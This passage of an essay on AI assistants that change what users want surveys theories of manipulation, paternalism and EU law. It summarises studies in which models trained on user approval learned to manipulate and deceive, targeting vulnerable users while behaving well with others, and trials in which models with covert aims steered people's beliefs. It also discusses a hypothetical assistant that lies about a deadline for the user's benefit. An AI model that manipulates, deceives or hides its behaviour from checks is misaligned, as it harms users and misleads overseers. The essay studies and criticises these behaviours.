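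L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to doubt the authority of earlier selves. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Because people facing such a choice can't know what the new life would be like or judge it by the values they would come to hold, Paul concludes that they have no ordinary rational basis for choosing. Leaving nursing to paint may be a choice of this kind for Dana. An assistant could tell her how satisfied other former nurses are, but the change would already have altered the people answering.

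Krister Bykvist suggests in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006) that a person consider the different people they could become and how each would judge the world they would live in. For Dana, this means comparing what she would think of nursing as a nurse with what she would think of painting as a painter. Sensible people often advise their friends this way, and it avoids giving one moment of her life control over all the others. But it relies on the judgement of future selves, including those like Bob the believer, who is delighted with his life. Carroll and colleagues point out that relying on this judgement is questionable when the adviser can influence who the person becomes.

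Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) combines the selves instead, by taking a weighted average of their values. With weight w on the earlier self, the value of an option is

V = w × U(earlier self) + (1 − w) × U(later self).

Applying this to Bob also requires the believer's score for doing nothing, which is −100 in Diana's version. With equal weights, showing Bob a conspiracy theory is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0 per step, while leaving him alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so equal weighting favours converting him. Leaving him alone scores higher only if his usual self gets more than 20/31 of the weight, or about 65%. The same weights would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

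Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew made real progress, but they doubt that anyone could choose such weights in practice for a long series of decisions. If a system reconsidered the weights at every step, it might begin plans that it later abandoned. The weights are also hard to separate from the values, because the usual Bob presumably considered how happy he would be as a believer when he gave the idea −100. The average also makes sense only if a score of 100 means the same to both Bobs. If the usual Bob knew how the system used his scores, he could protect himself by answering −1,000, and the believer could exaggerate his score too.

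Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that this judgement can mislead when the nudge has changed the values behind it, and suggested that both the earlier and the later self should approve. ParetoUD extends this idea to a series of actions. Requiring both approvals would prevent the system from converting Bob, but it would also prevent the trainer from nudging Diana, who objects beforehand.

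How much this disagreement matters depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist could accept real-time reward if the scores measured pleasure accurately, and an objective-list theorist would say that Bob's false beliefs make his life worse whatever he thinks of them. Only theories that base a person's good on what he wants need to decide which of his wants count, but developers who rely on ratings have the same problem whether or not they hold such a theory.

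Neither a person's earlier preferences nor their later ones seem to deserve priority in every case. Alice's earlier instruction deserves most weight when she predicted the later wish, expected it to be temporary and asked for help in resisting it. It deserves much less if she has since learned something relevant or has held the new view for a long time. A later self usually knows more about what living a particular life is like, so a painter's view of painting deserves weight. But if the system helped to produce the later view, the person's approval is poor evidence that the system benefited her, because successful manipulation would produce the same approval. Taking a weighted average of the earlier and later views doesn't solve this problem, since someone still has to decide how much a view counts when the system is partly responsible for it.

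### Evidence that systems change what people want

An incentive to change people matters only if models can learn to act on it in training. Marcus Williams and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with the rest, so a check on typical users could have missed the problem. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is evidence of what models can learn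 from approval, but not of how much real people's wants would change.

The best evidence about real people is the four-week trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, in which relationship-seeking models lost most of their early lead in engagement while users grew sadder to stop talking to them. By the end of the month, an objective based on enjoyment could therefore have ranked the models differently from one based on how much people would miss the assistant. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the trial also found that giving a model access to earlier chats led people to see it more as a friend than a tool and to think AI in general more conscious, but had no effect on their social and emotional health. These changed beliefs could affect what people later want from the assistant.

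In Akbulut and colleagues' own five-day trial, repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent and useful people found the model and how close they felt to it. But all the groups talked to a model every day, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of time passing or of answering the same questions daily. The researchers read the conversations from a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content without being asked to. They rewrote its instructions to prevent this.

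A user preference that an assistant has stored can also affect later choices unrelated to it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models on twenty questions whose answers depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. When the model's memory contained nothing relevant, the models named an option without explaining the trade-off in 0 to 3% of answers. When the memory recorded that the user liked short answers, they did so in 3 to 38%. One model, for example, recommended taking the train to Edinburgh because it was better for the user's carbon footprint and usually easier with young children. The models were in effect deciding for users who had only asked for brevity, a small case of an earlier preference overruling a later one. The test did not follow what users then chose or came to want.

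### Proposals for governing the change

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk et al., 2025) introduced the term "socioaffective alignment" for this wider problem. It means aligning AI systems with human goals while taking account of how the AI and the user's social and psychological life affect each other. The paper argues that a relationship with an AI system changes both what a person wants and how she perceives what she is getting. In technical terms, the relationship alters both the reward function and the signal from which the system learns that function. If Dana comes to see the assistant as a friend, she may start to want its company more than an answer, and she may also rate the same answer more kindly because a friend gave it. A developer who saw her ratings rise could not tell whether her wants had changed, her perception had changed, or the advice had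 improved.

Commercial interests make this more worrying. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when long interaction makes a system's own objectives part of what its users want. An assistant might gradually lead Dana to value what its owner sells, then serve that preference faithfully. The paper presents this as a risk of personalisation and does not measure how often it happens.

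Kanwal and Tran have since extended the model of changing rewards. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They also represent a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, so their model can distinguish Alice's discovery that her diet was unnecessary from a change in how much she cares about her health. Finally, they separate the actions the system chooses from its developers' choices about the design of the interaction, such as how to frame options.

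In their proposal, the system tries to improve its estimate of the person's wellbeing, but only by policies that respect certain limits on how it may change her. The first limit concerns conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗ D(t) ≤ ε.

Here D(t) is how strongly the layers disagree about what to do at time t, γ (between 0 and 1) can reduce the weight of conflict in the distant future, and ε is the total conflict the developer will tolerate. A second limit restricts how much the person regrets the course of events, judged from her state of mind at the end. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system can shift someone's preferences or beliefs. They present this as a sketch, and a system would have to infer each quantity from what people say and do.

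A system could satisfy the first two limits in bad ways. Dana's layers conflict because she wants comfort tonight and also wants to become a painter. An assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her decide or by talking her out of painting. If it talked her out of painting, she might have no regrets at the end. The limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward because it relies on her final state of mind.

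Protecting Dana would therefore depend mostly on limiting the size of the change, but size is a poor guide to whether a change is good for her. A drawing course that convinced her she had talent might change her more than a year of mild discouragement would. A limit low enough to rule out the course could still permit the discouragement.

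## Telling acceptable influence from manipulation

A good drawing teacher seems to differ from a swindler in the method they use rather than in how much they change someone's plans. People usually call influence "manipulation" when they think it is wrong because of how it works, though they disagree about what exactly makes it wrong.

Developers can't avoid the question of what counts as manipulation by forbidding all influence, because influence includes any change in a person's beliefs, wants or actions that the system's behaviour causes. If Dana asks how to cut her hours at the hospital and the assistant lists three ways, she is probably more likely to try the one listed first. An assistant that aims to benefit her has to influence her, because it can do little for her without changing what she knows, wants or does.

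Some influence is clearly welcome. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an experiment in which 2,190 people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI model. After three turns, belief in the theories had fallen by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. Bengio and colleagues also warn that measures against manipulation will probably restrict useful educational and emotional uses of AI.

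The clearest cases are at the extremes. Rational persuasion, which uses honest reasons and evidence that the person can assess, is normally fine, while coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, normally isn't. Manipulation lies between them, but so do encouragement, jokes and the layout of a menu.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Four things that Dana's assistant might do show where the main accounts of manipulation disagree.

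- The warning: Dana has been painting in her bedroom with the window shut. The assistant tells her, truthfully and vividly, that years of breathing solvent fumes can damage a person's memory.
- The default: the assistant stops chatting at midnight unless Dana changes a setting.
- The warmth: whenever Dana says goodnight, the assistant tells her how much it enjoys their talks and asks one more tender question. Its developer has found that this keeps people talking.
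- The lie: Dana has put off applying for an evening course for a year. The assistant tells her that applications close tonight, which is false. She applies, gets a place and loves the course.

On one common account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This fits the warmth, since the extra question works on Dana without giving her any reason to stay up. It fits the lie less well, because Dana reasons soundly from what the assistant told her, and the lie works only because she does. The default also seems manipulative on this account, because people mostly keep default settings without thinking about them, but that is a harsh judgement of something Dana can change in seconds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), another study from Google DeepMind, uses a broader version that counts misrepresenting information as a way of bypassing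 someone's reasoning. This covers the lie but makes "bypassing" a rather loose description.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something the manipulator regards as a mistake. This explains why the warning is acceptable if Dana's fear fits the danger, but manipulative if the assistant deliberately makes her more frightened than the danger warrants. The lie is plainly trickery, but the default isn't, unless its designer expects people to mistake it for expert advice.

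Noggle's account depends on what the manipulator thinks, which makes it hard to apply to AI. Dana may come to feel that the assistant misses her, but the assistant may have no view about whether her feeling is a mistake, and its developers may never have considered the question. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls trickery the most influential account and grants that it avoids the counterexamples that defeated simpler ones, but he rejects it. In a later overview, *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), Klenk asks how we should judge cases in which a system misleads people and no human intention explains it.

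Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2018) that manipulation is at its core "hidden influence". In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. The warning influences Dana openly. The assistant's warmth is different because she notices it but not the reason for it, and if she is lonely, it exploits her loneliness.

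But manipulation can also be open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation, including nagging someone continually and making it clear that you will sulk if she refuses. Most people who have lived with a sulker know exactly how the sulking works on them, so it is hard to argue that the tactic is still hidden because the victim doesn't see how it works.

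Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy. Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. This seems right about single incidents. One false deadline hardly stops Dana from running her own life, although a year of false deadlines might.

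Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method because it works, and is indifferent to whether it shows the other person the reasons relevant to their choice. Manipulation doesn't require trickery or secrecy. The same words about solvents could be acceptable if the assistant chose them to show Dana the danger, but manipulative if it chose them because frightened users comply. This account suits AI systems better than one based on intentions, because we can ask what a developer's training rewarded.

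Judging influence by whether it was chosen to show people reasons risks counting too much as manipulation. Designers often choose defaults because people stick to them, so many defaults would count. Even a clear explanation of compound interest might count if the assistant had learned to give it only because raters liked it. A defender can answer that the raters liked it for being clear, so the training did favour showing people reasons. That is plausible in this example, but the verdict then depends on facts about training that outsiders rarely have.

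| Account | The warning | The default | The warmth | The lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Unclear, since fear can prompt thought or replace it | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation only if false information counts as bypassing reason |
| Trickery | Acceptable if the fear fits the danger | Acceptable, unless it passes for advice | Manipulation if the aim is a mistaken attachment | Manipulation |
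| Hidden influence that exploits weakness | Acceptable | Depends on whether Dana knows about it | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Indifference to the person's reasons | Depends on why the assistant chose it | Probably manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

The accounts differ most over the default, which is a kind of nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term for changes to how options are presented that steer people without removing any option. Experimenters also disagree about nudges. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging from manipulation, while *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) lists defaults among manipulative tactics. Its example is an assistant that tells a customer most people take the premium option and that "it's the default for a reason". The objectionable part is surely the sales pitch. A default seems acceptable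 if Dana can easily find and change it and the designer would happily explain its purpose to her.

Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Even people following the same instructions can find this hard. Two trained annotators used a five-point scale to rate how manipulative 17 of Shen and colleagues' conversations were. They gave the same score to only 35% of the conversations, though their scores tended to rise and fall together.

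### Disclosure and endorsement

A developer could do without an agreed definition if a simpler test sorted the cases correctly. One possible test is whether an influence would still work if the assistant disclosed it. The lie would fail this test, because Dana wouldn't rush to meet a deadline she knew was invented, while the default would probably pass. The warmth might lose much of its appeal if the assistant explained that it asks one more question because this keeps people subscribed.

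Influence that depends on concealment is therefore suspect, but influence that works even when disclosed may still be manipulative, as open sulking is. Disclosure also doesn't reliably protect people. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective against manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are as easy to deceive as anyone else. This is not strong evidence against the test, because such labels don't disclose the purpose of the influence. Dana already knows that she is talking to an AI system, but not why it encourages her to stay.

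Endorsement beforehand is more useful. If Dana asks the assistant to nag her until she applies for the course, she can hardly complain that it manipulated her by nagging. Such endorsement works best when she has named the method. A general request to help her become a painter doesn't cover invented deadlines. If she told the assistant to do whatever it takes, including lying, she would have reason to doubt every deadline it mentioned. Her request might also result from earlier influence, for instance if the assistant had spent a month telling her that she needs to be pushed.

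As Bob's conversion showed, a person's later endorsement of an influence is weak evidence that it was acceptable if the influence itself produced the endorsement. Suppose a developer believes that 80% of an assistant's major interventions helped people and 20% manipulated them, and that 90% of each group later say they are glad. The manipulated share of the glad people is still 20%, so their approval doesn't help the developer distinguish help from manipulation. If 95% of the manipulated people said they were glad, that share would rise to 21%, and approval would be very slight evidence of manipulation.

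In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations. They looked for three ways an assistant could disempower a user: distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgements with its own, or leading her to act against her values. They rated the potential for each and, separately, looked for signs that the harm had happened.

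Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which was more often than for either of the other harms. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The classifiers found signs of actual distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

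Users reacted differently to the two harms. Some had sent messages written by the AI to partners or relatives and soon regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs, for example that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, showed no regret and kept believing them. Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received thumbs-up ratings more often than average, while those in which users had acted against their values received them less often.

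The second result follows partly from the method, because the classifiers used expressions of regret to identify actions against a person's values. The first is more informative because it implies that a developer who relied on later approval would reward the assistant for false beliefs that users never noticed. Ordinary training may not correct this either. The researchers used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering ones. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share that were disempowering.

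The study looked at each conversation in isolation, so it could not show whether someone changed her mind a week later, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Much of what it found isn't manipulation on most accounts, because users often asked for the moral verdict or the script that the assistant gave them. An assistant's influence can evidently harm people without anyone tricking them, so a rule against manipulation would not fully protect them.

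One way to repair the test is to tell people how the assistant influenced them before asking whether they approve. If Dana learns that the deadline was false, she may be glad about the course and still object to the lie. She could then judge the result and the method separately, which a thumbs-up doesn't let her do. But someone who believes the police are watching her may think the explanation is part of the plot.

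### Why a good result does not excuse the method

It also seems natural to ask whose interest an influence serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, gives the example of an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. If her vital signs suggest a health risk, the prompt supports her. If the agent's main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules about customers' behaviour, the same prompt may be exploitative manipulation. Jenkins and colleagues think current frameworks can't reliably distinguish such cases.

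This test is practical because outsiders can often check for a conflict of interest. An auditor who found that the developer rewarded the assistant for longer conversations would have good grounds for objecting to the warmth. But a developer who used only this test would wrongly object to an assistant honestly giving Dana the case for donating blood, because donating mainly serves other people. The developer would also miss the lie about the deadline, which is manipulative even though it serves only Dana.

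Dana loves the course, so the lie is hard to condemn by its results. Klenk notes that influence with good aims can still use manipulative means, and that the ethical problem remains if the influence bypasses a person's reasoning or consent. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On their view, manipulation always involves a harmful process, because it fails to respect the person's deliberation, but it doesn't always lead to a harmful outcome. Even a hedonist, for whom an undiscovered lie does Dana no harm, can still think it wrong to lie to her, because a theory of what is good for Dana doesn't settle how others may treat her.

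Other reasons for caution don't depend on the value of autonomy. The lie helped Dana because the assistant happened to be right about the course. She might have been delaying because her mother was ill or because she couldn't afford the fees. If the assistant had argued honestly for applying, she could have told it so. An invented deadline pressures her to act before she mentions such facts, so manipulation weakens the best available check on the assistant's judgement of what is good for her.

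An assistant that lied whenever it predicted a benefit would also lie to thousands of people, far more than one friend's white lie affects, and some of its predictions would be wrong. Users who learned of this would have reason to doubt its true warnings too, and the solvent warning protects Dana only if she believes it.

None of this proves that benevolent manipulation is always wrong. Many of us would forgive a friend who pretended to have lost a drunk person's car keys to stop them from driving. Philosophers call manipulation *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that the fact that an act is manipulative always counts against it, but other considerations can outweigh that. Dana's application was not an emergency, and the assistant had an honest alternative. It could have pointed out that she had put off the form for a year and offered to fill it in with her that evening.

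### Whether the person can reason as well as before

Another test is how the influence affects a person's reasoning. Klenk worries that routine reliance on persuasive systems could erode people's capacity for independent judgement. The solvent warning does well on this test if the assistant also explains how ventilation helps and tells Dana where she can check the facts. The lie does badly because it gives her a false belief and no way to assess it.

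It is more sensible to require that an influence not weaken Dana's reasoning than to require that it strengthen it, since most jokes would fail the stricter test. Even so, some losses of skill hardly matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person can still understand their situation and act on their values. It would matter much more if Dana could no longer notice when the assistant was wrong.

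A developer could test for that loss by asking users, without the assistant's help, to explain a recent decision and give the best argument against it. The test would be slow, and assistants could learn to coach users to pass it. It could also miss selective use of the truth. An assistant that taught Dana a lot about nursing pensions but never mentioned part-time posts would improve her reasoning about pensions while pushing her towards staying full-time.

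Disclosure and conflict of interest seem the most useful of these tests for rejecting a method, because a developer can apply both before anyone gets hurt. A user's request can make an otherwise doubtful method acceptable if she named the method and knew what she was asking for. Her later approval should count mainly when she knows how the assistant influenced her, but her regret deserves attention whether or not she knows.

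### Counting tactics and measuring effects

Evaluators need measurable signs of manipulation. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues counted both manipulative tactics and changes in the participants. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Two other groups discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that had the covert goal of arguing for one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups, and not to deceive participants or invent misinformation with the other.

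Afterwards, the researchers measured whether people's views had moved in the intended direction. They also asked people to act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. In the policy conversations, a second AI model checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Telling a model not to deceive people evidently doesn't remove every manipulative tactic. But the extra tactics had little effect on people's opinions about policy. Both versions of the model strengthened participants' views and got their signatures more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions.

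The pattern varied by subject. For investments, the version instructed to manipulate strengthened people's views more than the other version did. For supplements, only the version instructed to manipulate reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer that tests an assistant in one country may learn little about its effects in another.

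People moved less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations. The model may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure tactics and effects separately, and the results support this. But neither figure measures successful manipulation, since the tactics figure includes attempts that persuaded nobody and the effects figure includes people who changed their minds because the model gave them a good argument. For this reason, the researchers call the effects figure "persuasive efficacy". The experiment also used invented funds and supplements, and ethics rules prevented it from causing serious harm.

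Shen and colleagues studied something closer to Dana's evenings. In their PUPPET project, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question about money, work, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim. For example, if a participant said she felt lonely, a version with a harmful aim would try to make her more dependent on it, while a version with a prosocial aim would promote her wellbeing. Each of these two versions came in a generic form and a form that used the participant's personal profile. Two comparison versions had no hidden aim, which made six conditions.

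Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved up or down by 15.7 points on average. A harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds that people would move towards the intended belief. A smaller repeat of the study with 115 people and a Gemini model produced almost the same average movement.

The researchers then scored the transcripts using nine measures from earlier methods for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The detectors may still spot suspicious language, as intended, but a developer couldn't use them to find the conversations that had changed people's beliefs most.

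Belief change doesn't measure harm in this study either. For example, one statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, and a person who comes to agree with it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Participants gave their second rating immediately, so the study doesn't show whether the changes lasted. It is good evidence that an AI with a hidden aim can steer people while giving ordinary advice, but weaker evidence of how much harm this does.

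### One message and two people

Even under an agreed test, the same words may count as manipulation for one listener and not for another. Suppose the danger from solvents deserves a fear of 5 on a scale of 10. Ravi, who enjoys risk, starts at 2, while Dana, who worries a lot, is already at 5. If a true but vivid warning adds three points, Ravi ends up with the right amount of fear and Dana with far too much. On Noggle's account, an assistant that foresaw both reactions and gave the warning anyway would be informing Ravi and manipulating Dana.

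Personalisation could help here, because an assistant that knew them both could give Ravi the vivid version and Dana a plain one. But it would have to know that Dana frightens easily, and someone who wanted to exploit her would need to know the same thing. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for digital environments that adapt to each person's habits of thought in this way. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent too closely fitted to one user could amplify her biases or be used to manipulate her.

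Studies disagree on how much personal information adds to persuasion. According to Bengio and colleagues, some find that it increases persuasiveness by about three percentage points, and others find a small effect or none. These are averages, though, and may not describe the many users who are in difficulty. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300.

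Drawing a separate line for each person would also require a system to predict how each person will react. Shen and colleagues gave four AI models the full transcripts and participants' first ratings, and asked them to predict the second ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and the most accurate predictions were wrong by 14.3 points on average. Participants' ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, so predicting no change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate as the best predictions, and more accurate than some of the models. Adding each participant's profile, including age, personality and moral values, clearly improved only one model's predictions.

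Those models had already read the conversation. An assistant deciding what to say next has less information, so drawing a separate line for each user doesn't look workable yet. Such lines would also be almost impossible to enforce, because no outsider could tell whether a message had crossed a particular user's line.

A fixed minimum standard for all users is more practical. An assistant could be honest, have no hidden commercial aims, and never use signs of distress to keep someone talking. Within those limits, it could adapt to individuals, relying mostly on what they have told it and becoming gentler if they show signs of panic. It would sometimes be too gentle with Ravi, but he could tell it so. Regulators could check that the assistant meets the standard by posing as several invented users, some of them vulnerable, asking the same question as each, and comparing the answers.

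### What European law prohibits

The EU AI Act prohibits much less than this. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans cover systems that have this effect, whether or not it is their objective, so a regulator need not prove that anyone meant to manipulate. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the bans apply only where the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm".

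Article 5 has applied since February 2025, when the European Commission also published guidelines on interpreting it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The guidelines count physical, psychological and financial damage as harm, and they exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

The requirement of significant harm makes Article 5 easier to apply than any of the philosophers' accounts, because a court can often recognise serious harm without deciding what manipulation is. It also excludes most of what might happen to Dana. The lie about the deadline is deceptive, but it got her onto a course she loves. The assistant's nightly warmth might fall under the ban if it contributed to a breakdown, but probably not if she lost some sleep and a few friendships.

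Akbulut and colleagues chose a lower threshold for their evaluation, partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. The preamble to the Act recognises that harm can accumulate over time, but accumulated harm would still be difficult to prove, since even large trials have struggled to measure the effect of AI use on loneliness. A company could therefore comply with Article 5 and still sell an assistant that keeps millions of people awake for an extra half-hour each night.

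## Who may decide what counts as a user's benefit

A company that wanted to give Dana that half-hour back could have its assistant stop talking to her at midnight. If the company announced this, few people would call it manipulation. But unless Dana had asked for it, it would be paternalism, which means interfering with or steering someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Whether the company would be entitled to do this depends partly on why she is still awake.

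### Correcting a choice and overriding it

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force on an adult only to prevent harm to others, partly because people usually know their own circumstances best and care most about how their lives go. But he thought a bystander may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, the bystander should only warn the person, unless the person is a child, delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

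Joel Feinberg developed this distinction in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism interferes with a choice only when ignorance, illness or pressure means that it isn't really the person's own, or briefly, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that is informed and voluntary. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. If Dana stays up because she wrongly believes that four hours' sleep does her no harm, an assistant that interrupts to correct her is softly paternalistic at most. If she knows that it harms her and would still rather talk, cutting her off is hard paternalism.

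Some writers confusingly call paternalism "soft" when its methods are gentle. A default that quietly steers a well-informed user away from what she wants is gentle, but it is hard paternalism in Feinberg's sense.

Hardly any choice is fully informed, so an assistant could find some tiredness or ignorance behind almost anything Dana does and use it to justify stepping in. Feinberg's answer was that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more certain we should be that it is voluntary. An assistant following this rule would let Dana waste an evening without comment, but might ask her to look again in the morning before it sends her resignation letter.

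Gerald Dworkin allowed more paternalism than Mill did. In "Paternalism" (1972), he argued that rational people might accept some restrictions in advance as insurance against their own weakness. One of his examples was Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Odysseus gave that order himself, but Dworkin also appealed to what fully rational people would agree to. This brings back the problems of idealised preferences, because somebody else has to say what Dana would have agreed to.

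### The standard "as judged by themselves"

To avoid imposing anyone's values on people, Thaler and Sunstein wrote in *Nudge* (2008) that nudges should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". This standard appeals to developers because it seems to require no theory of wellbeing.

The standard works well when people know what they want. In a 2018 article, Sunstein gave the example of a GPS device, which helps drivers reach a destination they have already chosen. He thought the standard could also handle people who want to overcome a self-control problem. He found it harder to apply when a nudge shapes the preferences people later use to judge that nudge, as happened to Bob.

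Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the idea behind the standard in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that economists who use the standard picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the shell distorts the agent's choices, so the economist tries to remove the distortions and recover the agent's true preferences. Infante and his co-authors saw no good reason in psychology to believe such an agent exists.

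Their argument is easiest to follow with Thaler and Sunstein's favourite example, a cafeteria. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Cake appeals to her more when she sees it first, even though she isn't mistaken about the calories. With perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning, she might still feel the same pull, and she couldn't work out by logic which of the two choices was distorted. A manager who puts the fruit first because it is what she "really" wants is therefore relying on his own judgement of what she wants.

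Dana wants a frank adviser at lunchtime and a comforting one at midnight. A developer may assume the lunchtime Dana is the real one, much as Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that Ravi's reflective self knows what is good for him. This may well be right, but her behaviour alone can't establish it. This objection is much weaker if Dana says she wants help to stop asking every night, because the assistant can then rely on her request rather than on a theory about a hidden self.

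### Leaving the decision to users

Anderson and colleagues base their proposal on requests of this kind. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode that it optimises for long-term wellbeing and that users enter only by choice. The ordinary assistant would remain available. In the new mode, people would choose among three roles:

- A *concierge* does what the user asks.
- A *collaborator* thinks the problem through with her.
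- A *coach* challenges her when it matters.

An assistant that pushes back would have to give a brief reason based on the evidence or on goals the user has stated. The user could override the assistant, change the goal or switch the assistant's role. If Dana chose the coach, it might point out that she has asked the same question 30 times and had hoped to decide by summer. If she replied that she only wanted comfort tonight, it should comfort her.

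Consent resolves most of the worry about paternalism, but the roles affect how hard the assistant pushes much more than the direction it pushes in. The provider would still decide how to measure and weight outcomes such as regret and clarity. Dana has chosen a coach, but she hasn't said how much calm she would give up for achievement.

Laukkonen and colleagues would also let users decide what counts as their own benefit, which they call "user-authored" flourishing. They compare the system to a lawyer or doctor, whose clients benefit from expertise but keep the final choice. The comparison is helpful, but clients can trust a lawyer partly because the law requires lawyers to act in their clients' interests and professional bodies can bar them from practising. An assistant that takes instructions from Dana has no comparable duty to her unless someone creates one.

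### Letting developers decide within limits

AI companies already decide much of what counts as a user's benefit in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced a version of the Model Spec organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI sets the boundaries by writing the Spec. Businesses that build on its models direct their own products within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the business.

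A passage on paternalism in the new text, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and also rejects optimising for immediate approval. If a user is about to send an angry email that she may regret, GPT can raise this and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. This is close to the position of Infante and his co-authors, and to Mill's treatment of the risky bridge, where the bystander gives a warning and then lets the person decide whether to cross.

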